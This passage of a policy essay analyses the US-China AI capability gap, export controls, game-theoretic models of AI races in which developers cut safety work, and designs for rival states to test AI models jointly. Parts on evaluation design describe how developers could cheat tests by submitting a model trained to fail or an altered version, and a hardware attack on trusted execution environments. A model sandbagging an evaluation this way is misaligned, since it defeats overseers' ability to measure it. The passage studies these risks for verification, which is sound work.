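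American companies have conflicting interests. A chip seller benefits if officials think exports hardly narrow the lead, while a company that sells access to closed models benefits if officials restrict its Chinese competitors. The same company may also want officials to believe that China is close, because that makes regulation at home look dangerous. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Bloomberg columnist suggested that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies for this reason, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*. Because companies lobby on both sides, there is no reason to expect their interests to make governments consistently overestimate what they give away.

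### Hawkish biases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that many well-documented errors of judgment push leaders toward suspicion and conflict. People tend to overestimate their own side's strength. They attribute an opponent's behavior to hostile character and overlook the pressures the opponent is under. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they think less of a proposal when the other side makes it. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon have discussed, Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli peace plan less favorably when they believed Palestinians had written it.

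Most of these biases could make a government refuse a good deal without changing its estimate of how much the gap would narrow. In Grieco's formula, seeing hostility everywhere raises *k*, the sensitivity to relative gains, and disliking the other side's proposals lowers *V*, the state's own gain. A strong dislike of losses makes each month of lost lead feel worse but doesn't change how many months the government expects to lose. Only optimism clearly affects the estimate, because officials who underestimate the rival's ability will expect it to gain more from a shared model than it would.

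Optimism is the psychological cause that best fits the claim that governments overestimate what they give away, and it is the opposite of the fear behind the missile gap. The atomic bomb case is consistent with this explanation, though the analysts may instead have paid too little attention to the subject. More seriously, findings from experiments on individuals may not apply to governments, where agencies check and dispute each other's figures. Kahneman and Renshon also didn't argue that hawks are always wrong, since some opponents really are hostile.

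Better information reduced the errors about bombers and missiles within a few years, though people's interests and biases had presumably not changed much. Ignorance therefore seems to have allowed the large errors, while fear, interest and assumptions about Soviet priorities influenced whether people guessed too high or too low. Officials who estimate the effect of a transfer have no equivalent of a satellite photograph, so similar errors could last much longer.

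### One estimate, several policies

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the American lead was three to six months. He had some basis for the figure. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* quotes him comparing R1 to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier.

Sacks gave the same range in June, this time to warn that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House later clarified that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). He also used the short lead to argue against strict export controls. In an interview reported by The Japan Times, he said that before DeepSeek people had thought Chinese models were years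 behind, and that China had become good at evading the controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he also blamed overly strict rules on hardware exports for helping Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to catch up.

Supporters of controls start from a similar estimate of the gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that China's best models trailed American ones by "several months or more", and that a shortage of computing power, caused partly by export controls, was holding Chinese laboratories back. David Feith, who had earlier been responsible for technology policy on the National Security Council, told a Senate committee that export controls were important to preserving American advantages (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

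A lead of six months is compatible with both positions because it doesn't show what the lead would have been without controls. The controls have doubled the lead if it would otherwise have been three months, and had no effect if it would have been six anyway. The lead could even have been longer without them, if they drove China to build up industries that it would otherwise have neglected. Garthoff criticizes American estimates of the Soviet Union for the same omission, because they treated Soviet plans as fixed even though American policy could influence what the Soviet Union built.

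Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July 2026. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that "analysts" had told the South China Morning Post the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Epoch's scores put it more than four months behind. Liu (2026), in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, wrote that the model had renewed doubts about whether export curbs work. Bessent, Thorbecke and Sacks each used it as evidence for a different policy. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", along with adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Thorbecke, in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*, concluded that the United States needed better open models of its own. Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața* reported that Sacks, who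 had left the White House in March, called the model worrying and blamed American rules, including bans on new data centers.

### From the H200 to the November rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. His administration tightened the rules on 16 November 2026 by extending license requirements to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

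The new threshold for a license equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, that many chips could do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth as many as the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example. Without a license, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing for research or a modest service, but not enough at any one site to train a large frontier model in a reasonable time.

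The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt from the rule on rented computing.

The Commerce Department said it acted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds political reasons. The department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump, who was about to meet Xi, often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. A scandal may also have contributed. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of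 his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

None of these explanations depends on a new estimate of the lead. The rule mainly closed a way of using advanced chips without the license that a sale to China would require, and it didn't reverse the H200 decision. Policy loosened and then tightened while Sacks used the same range, three to six months, from January 2025 onward, and most estimates in 2026 were only slightly higher. Officials may have seen secret estimates that changed their minds, but there is no good public evidence that an estimate of the lead determined either decision.

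### The case for controls and the case for selling

People who favor controls can accept that China is only a few months behind in models and argue that chips matter for this very reason, since the American lead in chips is longer and Chinese laboratories lack computing power. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. The difference reflects limited capital as well as controls. Liu reports that when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers after two days. More chips would have let the company serve more customers and perhaps train a successor sooner, and they would have remained useful for years.

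Those who favor selling can reply that China built Kimi K3 despite the controls. Chinese companies have rented, stockpiled and smuggled chips, and Sacks put Huawei at most two years behind American designers. If China will soon make enough chips as good as the H200, selling the H200 only gives China such chips some months earlier. American sales could also slow Huawei by taking some of its customers. Bessent's remark in November that China had ordered few H200s also supports their case. If he is right, anyone who predicted that H200 sales would quickly erase much of the American lead has so far overestimated their effect.

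But the small number of orders is weak evidence of how much the chip could help China. If China is holding back to build its own supply, as Bessent said, a change of policy in Beijing could quickly increase orders. China is also asking for more advanced chips, which suggests it expects those to help it more. The argument that a sale adds little is therefore fairly strong for the H200 now, but much weaker for the chips the United States still refuses to sell.

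## Whether knowing the gap makes rivals more cautious

Better estimates of the capability gap should help governments if poor estimates lead them to refuse good deals and accept bad ones. But learning the size of the gap may also change how a government develops AI. Economists and political scientists have modeled races in which competitors gain speed by neglecting safety. In the simplest of these models, knowing a rival's capability makes developers more careful if the gap is large and more reckless if it is small.

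### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

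With two teams, let µ be 2 and *e* be 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. A team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster. The disasters would cancel out the extra wins, so both teams stay fully safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team has little reason to take risks because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team rarely wins and so loses little by giving up safety for a better chance. The stronger team still always wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

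If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, the laggard would give up all its safety to overtake, so the leader has to cut its own safety until even that wouldn't let the laggard pass. When *e* is lower, the laggard considers a disaster worse than losing, so the leader can be safer.

Suppose the two capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If both are public, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, publishing them lowers the risk from 40 percent to zero. The table shows the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas.

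| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range µ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger grows as teams know more. The second row is an exception, and they note that public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low. With five teams, publishing capabilities makes almost no difference. The finding that total ignorance is safest has little practical use, because AI developers test their own models constantly.

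### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states choose their safety levels as before, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability:

P = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *k* is a state's score, its capability minus its safety. The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

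When information is public and enmity is 1, two equal states each choose a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 67 percent when *m* is 6 and 33 percent when *m* is 3. It is zero when *m* is 2, because lowering safety then adds too little to a state's chance of winning. If one state is ahead by 1 and *m* is 6, the risk is 19 percent. The leader chooses a safety level of about 0.95 and the laggard only 0.2, so about three-quarters of that risk comes from the 18 percent chance that the laggard wins.

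Whether disclosure helps on average therefore depends on decisiveness. In the main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public lowers the risk if *m* is below 6 and raises it above that. Close competitors gain little by cutting corners when luck matters a lot, and disclosure mainly stops weak states from gambling. But if a small advantage nearly decides the race, disclosure lets close competitors see exactly when a gamble is worth taking. The harm from disclosure doesn't keep growing with *m*, though. If the better score always won, the 2013 formulas would give a risk of about 49 percent in this illustration whether or not capabilities were public.

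Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical examples of each combination. American officials could not check Khrushchev's missile boasts, which led them to think the United States was behind. The country had 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Sputnik showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a regional race.

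These cases fit the model but don't test it well. The missile race was mainly about building more weapons, not about neglecting safety, and South Africa's neighbors might not have raced even if they had known. The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a mistaken estimate driving a dangerous project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

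### Why rivals may not tell the truth

Rivals could in principle end the uncertainty by telling each other what they have. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they often don't. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and which each has an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split can give both that much.

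Rivals could correct misjudgments of their relative strength by sharing what they know about their own capabilities. But a state that seems stronger gets a better deal, so weak states have the same reason as strong ones to claim strength, and the other side learns nothing from the claim. States also hide real strengths that an opponent could counter if it knew about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even. Japan knew much more than Russia about the reformed Japanese army, but Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about it.

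The same problem can block a sale of AI technology. Suppose American officials think a transfer would move China forward by five months, and they want something worth at least four months of progress in return. Chinese officials know their own unreleased models and expect to gain only two months, so they will offer no more than two months' worth. If they tell the Americans how little they expect to gain, the Americans can't tell whether it is true, because China would claim a small gain even if it expected a large one, to get a lower price.

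A leader may exaggerate its lead to convince a rival that catching up is hopeless, or to win customers and allies. It may also play the lead down, because an alarming lead could push the rival to speed up, as Sputnik pushed the United States. A laggard may exaggerate its progress to show that export controls don't work or to bargain from strength. It may also hide its progress, because strong results can bring tighter controls and make the leader work faster. Because both sides have reasons to lie in either direction, officials can't correct a rival's claims by adding or subtracting a fixed number of months.

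Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it requires a sacrifice that a weaker state would be unwilling to make. Publishing a strong model's weights meets this test fairly well, because a weak developer has no such model to publish and a strong one gives its work away. But publication proves only that the developer is at least that capable, not that it has nothing better. Letting outsiders look for hidden models could help show that, but it creates security risks of its own.

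Information about capability also doesn't remove other causes of conflict. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and puts more weight on his other explanation, that states can't reliably commit to keeping a bargain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models games in which one state doesn't know whether the other would use a decisive advantage to violate its sovereignty.

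### How AI differs from these races

In these models, the size of an American lead of four to eight months depends on how much time a developer could save by dropping all its safety work. Suppose that would save six months, which is how long OpenAI spent on such work before releasing GPT-4. A four-month lead is then a gap of 0.67 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the risk is 33 percent with enmity at 1. If dropping safety work would save only one month, the leader can be fully safe with the same four-month lead. The time saved is unclear because developers use staff and computing power for safety during training as well as for testing before release.

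In both models each competitor chooses its own safety level, but in the United States and China, companies make most of these decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An American company may worry more about another American company than about China. If so, a better estimate of the gap between the countries would change its behavior little. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms devote less of them to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

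Several companies run powerful models at once, and any of them could cause an accident, so the winner's safety is not all that matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed their model so that the loser's safety also affected the risk, the risk rose at every level of information, because each state bore less of the harm from its own carelessness.

The value of winning is also uncertain. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies an enmity close to 1, but companies that are behind still sell their models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the value of winning with a winner's advantage *W*, where a country that loses safely still gets 1 − *W*. If *W* is 0.2, the loser gets 80 percent of the prize and so has much less reason to take risks to win.

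### Models of a continuing race

In a race that lasts years, rivals can react to each other, so information has a use it lacks in a one-time contest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms would avoid that risk if both kept pace with safety research, which the paper calls pacing. Fudenberg and Koh interpret the players as companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

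Each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay. If a firm stops pacing and develops at full speed, its extra lead when the rival finds out is:

hidden lead = delay × (1 − *g*)

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. If the delay is 3.5 months, roughly that of Mythos Preview, and *g* is one half, the hidden lead is 1.75 months of work at maximum speed.

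The firms can't sustain pacing at any delay if the danger is low, but they can at every delay if it is high enough. Between those levels, pacing works only if the delay is short, and the longest workable delay rises steeply with the danger. With rates from one of the paper's illustrations and a constant risk above the safety line, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest workable delay about seven times as long. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. But both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

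Faster detection can even make rivals less cautious. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that decide when to stop development for good, each worried that the other may never stop. If trust is moderate, learning sooner of a rival's stop can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Still faster detection makes stopping safe again. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answering "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

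In some recent models, information about the gap has no effect on caution. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, a formula much like Grieco's. Extra capability is then worth the same whether the country is far ahead or just behind, so learning the size of the gap gives it no reason to slow down.

### What carries over to sharing

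The race models estimate how much safety a competitor gives up, but a government considering a transfer has to decide whether to change the gap itself, so the models' percentages don't predict the result of a transfer. They do suggest that a smaller gap can make both sides less careful, a risk the government would miss if it counted only the months of lead it lost.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, dropping all safety work would save six months, and enmity is 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be fully safe when capabilities are public. If a transfer cuts the lead to three months, the leader's safety falls to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity. If the transfer halved enmity, the leader could be fully safe again. Sharing a safety method that halved the time safety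 work takes would also restore full safety, even if enmity stayed at 1.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But when the laggard is very hostile, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. Telling a very hostile rival that it is far behind could therefore make it take more risks.

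*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closest to modeling the sharing decision. In its model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, the leader shares other discoveries in return, and both keep the agreement out of self-interest. But if being first is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race only when the gap is in a middle range. Two governments would need a reasonable estimate of the gap to know whether the deal could last, and a transfer that changed the gap too much could undermine it.

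## How rival states could measure capability together

If the United States and China each measure the AI capability gap alone, they will probably disagree, because each gets better performance from its own country's models than from the other's. Measuring together could bring their estimates closer. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar disputes during the Cold War. A joint measurement helped resolve one about the size of nuclear explosions, but years of exchanging figures failed to resolve another about the number of soldiers.

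### The joint nuclear measurement of 1988

In 1974 the two superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The American government estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. The magnitude of these waves rises with the yield roughly as follows:

magnitude = c + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield)

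The constant c depends on the ground. American scientists knew it best for their test site in Nevada, where they could compare the waves with known yields. But the rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and absorbs more of the waves' energy. The same bomb therefore produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan. With a difference of 0.35, the Nevada formula would make a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 410 kilotons.

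The American government corrected for part of this difference, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. Even an error of 0.1 would make 150 kilotons look like 200. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, instead found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

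That summer, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions at the test site. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The visitors' main tool was a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger bomb produces a faster shock wave at a given distance, so engineers could calculate the yield from the wave's speed through the surrounding rock, without knowing how waves travel across a continent. Because equipment so close to a bomb could also pick up information about its design, the two sides had to agree in detail on what the visitors could bring.

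Scientists also recorded the Soviet explosion with seismometers. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used four stations within 750 kilometers. They estimated the yield from waves that travel mainly through the earth's crust and so largely avoid the deeper rock that had caused the dispute. The Nevada formula gave 118 kilotons for these waves, well below the limit.

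The explosion gave seismologists a reading from the Soviet site that they could compare with a measurement made next to the bomb, and they had records of many earlier tests there. One explosion could not prove that all of those earlier Soviet tests had been legal. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analyzed all the explosions that international earthquake catalogs had reported at the site from 1965 to 1988. In 1990 the two governments agreed on rules for measuring future tests, including cable measurements of those planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December.

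AI testers could do something similar with a model that both sides can already run. Suppose American and Chinese institutes test the same open-weight Chinese model on the same tasks, and the Americans get 43 points while the Chinese get 50. If the Chinese result is honest, the American method misses at least 7 points, and the Americans can look for the cause. They could also cautiously allow for a similar error when they test other Chinese models, though a correction for one model may not suit another. The two sides could then repeat the exercise with an open-weight American model to learn what the Chinese testers miss.

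### The troop count in Vienna

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over reducing their forces in Central Europe. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported having about 805,000 ground troops in the area. Western intelligence estimated roughly 150,000 more.

The difference mattered because the two sides were discussing an equal ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each, so accepting the other side's count meant accepting its view of a fair deal. NATO had about 790,000 troops and would have had to withdraw 90,000. The Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 by its own count and about 255,000 by the Western count.

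The two alliances also organized their armies differently. Some Eastern soldiers did construction, transport and other jobs that civilians did in the West, so the two sides could reach different totals because they disagreed about who counted as a soldier. Later exchanges gave more detail than the first totals, but not enough to compare the two counts unit by unit. The West had reason to withhold the evidence behind its own estimate, since releasing it could have exposed its intelligence sources. Neither side could therefore find out exactly where the difference of 150,000 came from.

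In December 1985, NATO stopped insisting on agreed totals before any reductions and proposed a small first withdrawal followed by inspections. The talks still ended in 1989 without a treaty. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which replaced them, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, which inspectors can count more easily than soldiers. But before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply.

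Exchanging AI test scores could fail for the same reasons. If a government reported only an overall score, the other side could not tell whether a surprising result came from the tasks, the token limit or a false report. The two governments might also disagree about what counts as a model, for example whether to include an unfinished internal version. If they agreed to assess only released models, a developer could exclude its best one by not releasing it, much as the Soviet Union kept tanks out of the count by moving them.

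### Four designs for AI

A shared assessment of AI could take at least four forms:

| Design | What the other side learns | Main ways to cheat | Does it cover internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed public test | Scores on questions that everyone can see | Training on the questions or close copies | Only if the developer enters one |
| One protocol that each side runs at home | The scores that each government reports | False reports, or testing a model other than the best | Yes, but the other side can't check |
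| A neutral tester | Scores, and anything the tester leaks | Submitting an altered model, or influencing the tester | Yes, if the developer trusts the tester |
| A joint test on protected hardware | Only the result both sides agreed to release | Submitting a model trained to fail, or breaking into the hardware | Yes, without revealing the weights, if the developer submits one |

#### An agreed public test

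Two governments could agree on a published set of tasks, a harness and a token limit, and anyone could then run the test. This design is the cheapest, and it is the easiest to criticize openly because both sides can inspect every question. UK AISI and CAISI used a public test, ExploitBench, in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The Chinese government did not help choose it, but Chinese researchers can examine its tasks for bias, which they can't do with CAISI's private PortBench.

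The obvious weakness is that questions can leak, a risk the two sides could reduce by writing new ones after the developers have submitted their models. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, does something similar by setting new problems every year. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek reported a similar result for one of its models in November, when the problems had been public for four months. A shared deadline would have made the two results easier to compare.

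OpenAI's result also shows that a public test can include an internal model without exposing its weights, since only the answers have to leave the company. But the developer decides whether to enter the model and whether to announce a disappointing score.

#### One protocol, run at home

In this design, each government tests its own country's models by the same rules and sends the results to the other. Weights never leave the country, testers can turn off safeguards, and developers can help with elicitation. The method could therefore in principle give the best estimate of what both sides' internal models can do.

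This design is also the closest to the Vienna exchange, because neither side can check the other's most important numbers. A lagging state could report a higher score than it got, and a leading state could test last year's model and present it as its best.

Open-weight models allow a partial check. If both governments have to report results for Kimi K3 and for an open American model, a large disagreement will show that one of them is testing badly or lying. But a government could report honestly on models the other side can run and lie only about the hidden ones. Agreement on open models is therefore good evidence that two institutes test the same way, but weak evidence that their other reports are true.

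The governments could also exchange more detailed results, with a score for each task, the number of attempts and the tokens used, which would make a false report harder to invent. But a developer could learn a rival's weaknesses from a detailed list of what the rival's model fails to do, or use a detailed account of how that model succeeds to improve its own.

#### A neutral tester

A third party could test models from both countries. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest's own graders marked the answers from a Google DeepMind model, which made the result more convincing than if the company had hired the grader. Independent graders could also check a government's claim about an internal model.

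The main difficulty is finding a tester that both sides trust with their secrets. The United Kingdom has one of the most experienced institutes, but it is an American ally and already tests Chinese models together with CAISI. A smaller country on good terms with both sides would be more neutral, though it might have less expertise and computing power. If developers handed over weights, the tester would hold both sides' most valuable models and be an obvious target for spies.

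An AI tester could publish scores without deciding who is ahead. Governments would convert the scores into months of lead themselves, so a dispute over the conversion wouldn't discredit the scores. The organization that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty similarly collects seismic and other signals from a worldwide network of stations and shares them with its member states, which each judge whether a signal came from a nuclear test.

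A neutral tester also has to know which model it is testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside evaluators and releasing it to customers. These changes may be innocent, but a developer could also deliberately submit a weaker or more obedient version for testing.

#### A joint test on protected hardware

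Some chips can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, an area designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is in it. The chip encrypts the area's contents in memory. In a process called attestation, it also signs a statement containing a digital fingerprint of the program and of each file it has loaded. Each fingerprint identifies exactly what was loaded without revealing its contents.

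*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a testing procedure based on this technology. It assumes that developers won't share weights, that auditors show their code and data only to regulators, and that nobody fully trusts the owner of the computers. The developer loads the model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test questions and grading code. The hardware runs the test, then signs the result for a public registry. The paper's prototype ran common tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

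In a test between governments, the Chinese side could supply the questions and the American side the model, or the reverse. Both sides would inspect the program that ran the test to make sure it could release only the agreed score. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information. The weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 contain trillions of bits, so a rival could learn almost nothing about them from the score.

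But the developer can't see whether the hidden questions are fair. The side that wrote them could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each question before the test and reveal a random sample afterward. If 50 of 500 questions were unfair, a random sample of 50 would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them. The two sides would then have to replace the revealed questions before the next test.

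A developer could also submit a model it had trained to fail the test. If the model has been released, the two sides could check that its fingerprint matches that of the version customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a comparison and suggests that more complex records could show whether one model is a slightly changed version of another. An internal model has no public version to compare with, so a match would prove only that the developer used the same file elsewhere in the company.

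The same paper describes secure outside evaluation as "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack, called TEE.fail, that supported the warning. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips. With such keys, a host could forge the signed statement that the test depends on.

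The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the test at home would have. The two sides could instead buy ordinary machines at random, guard them together in a third country and destroy the memory afterward. China might still object that American companies design most of these chips and hold the keys that identify genuine ones. A hacking test is more complicated because the model needs a simulated network to attack, and the entire network would have to run inside the protected system.

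These obstacles are serious but mostly engineering problems. A first test could use models whose theft would do little harm. Protected hardware is the most promising way for rivals to measure an internal model that its developer is willing to submit. Until the hardware is more secure, a common protocol with cross-checks on open models is more practical, and the two countries could start using one within months.

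### Models that nobody submits

None of the four designs can show that a developer has no better model elsewhere. To show that, inspectors would have to account for the computing power that could have trained one, which means monitoring large numbers of chips over long periods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have to defeat every layer. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined state.

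The paper also discusses earlier proposals by Petrie and Aarne for devices that record what passes through the network connecting the chips. The devices would sit inside enclosures that reveal tampering. Their records could help inspectors tell a large training run apart from many small jobs for customers. The records could reveal that a country had a large model it had not submitted, though they would not measure the model's capability.

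### When monitoring helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring often can't be both effective and safe. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to see that the other is complying. But that transparency may also reveal where a state's weapons are or how weak its defenses are, which would help an enemy attack. Arms control is possible only if some level of monitoring reassures the other side without exposing the state too much. Otherwise, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

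Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. UN inspectors needed wide access to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but the United States could also use that access to learn how to attack the Iraqi leadership. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraqi communications. Saddam Hussein's government therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no banned weapons to hide.

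Suppose officials can rule out a hidden frontier AI model only by inspecting data centers that hold 80 percent of a country's advanced chips. If the country thinks that opening data centers with more than half of its chips would expose it to sabotage, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Its concern would be reasonable. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. An inspector's map of data centers, power supplies and security systems would help a state carry out such sabotage.

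The four designs reveal much less than this. An overall score reveals little that would help an attacker, and protected hardware is meant to keep everything else secret. A detailed hacking test is more sensitive. If its questions include unpatched software flaws, whoever supplies them gives away possible weapons. A list of the attacks a country's best model can't carry out may also suggest which attacks the model can't recognize.

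Coe and Vaynman's argument is about agreements to limit weapons, where one hidden violation can leave the honest side in danger. A shared assessment does not limit weapons, so it can be useful even if it misses some models, provided neither side treats the result as complete. Hidden models become a bigger problem if a transfer depends on the result. If the United States agreed to sell better chips as long as its lead stayed above six months, China would have a strong reason to hide its best model, and the United States would want inspections to find it.

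The trade-off also affects the two countries differently. China gives up almost nothing by letting Americans test an open-weight model they have already downloaded. American developers keep their best weights closed, so they would risk more in a badly protected test. Chip inspections might be more sensitive for China, because they could show how many restricted chips its companies had obtained and from whom.

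The nuclear experiment of 1988 avoided most of this difficulty by measuring one explosion at an agreed place, with equipment that both sides had approved. Neither country had to open all its laboratories, and later monitoring was similarly narrow. The nearest AI equivalent would be a test on one model with one agreed output.

### International assessment bodies

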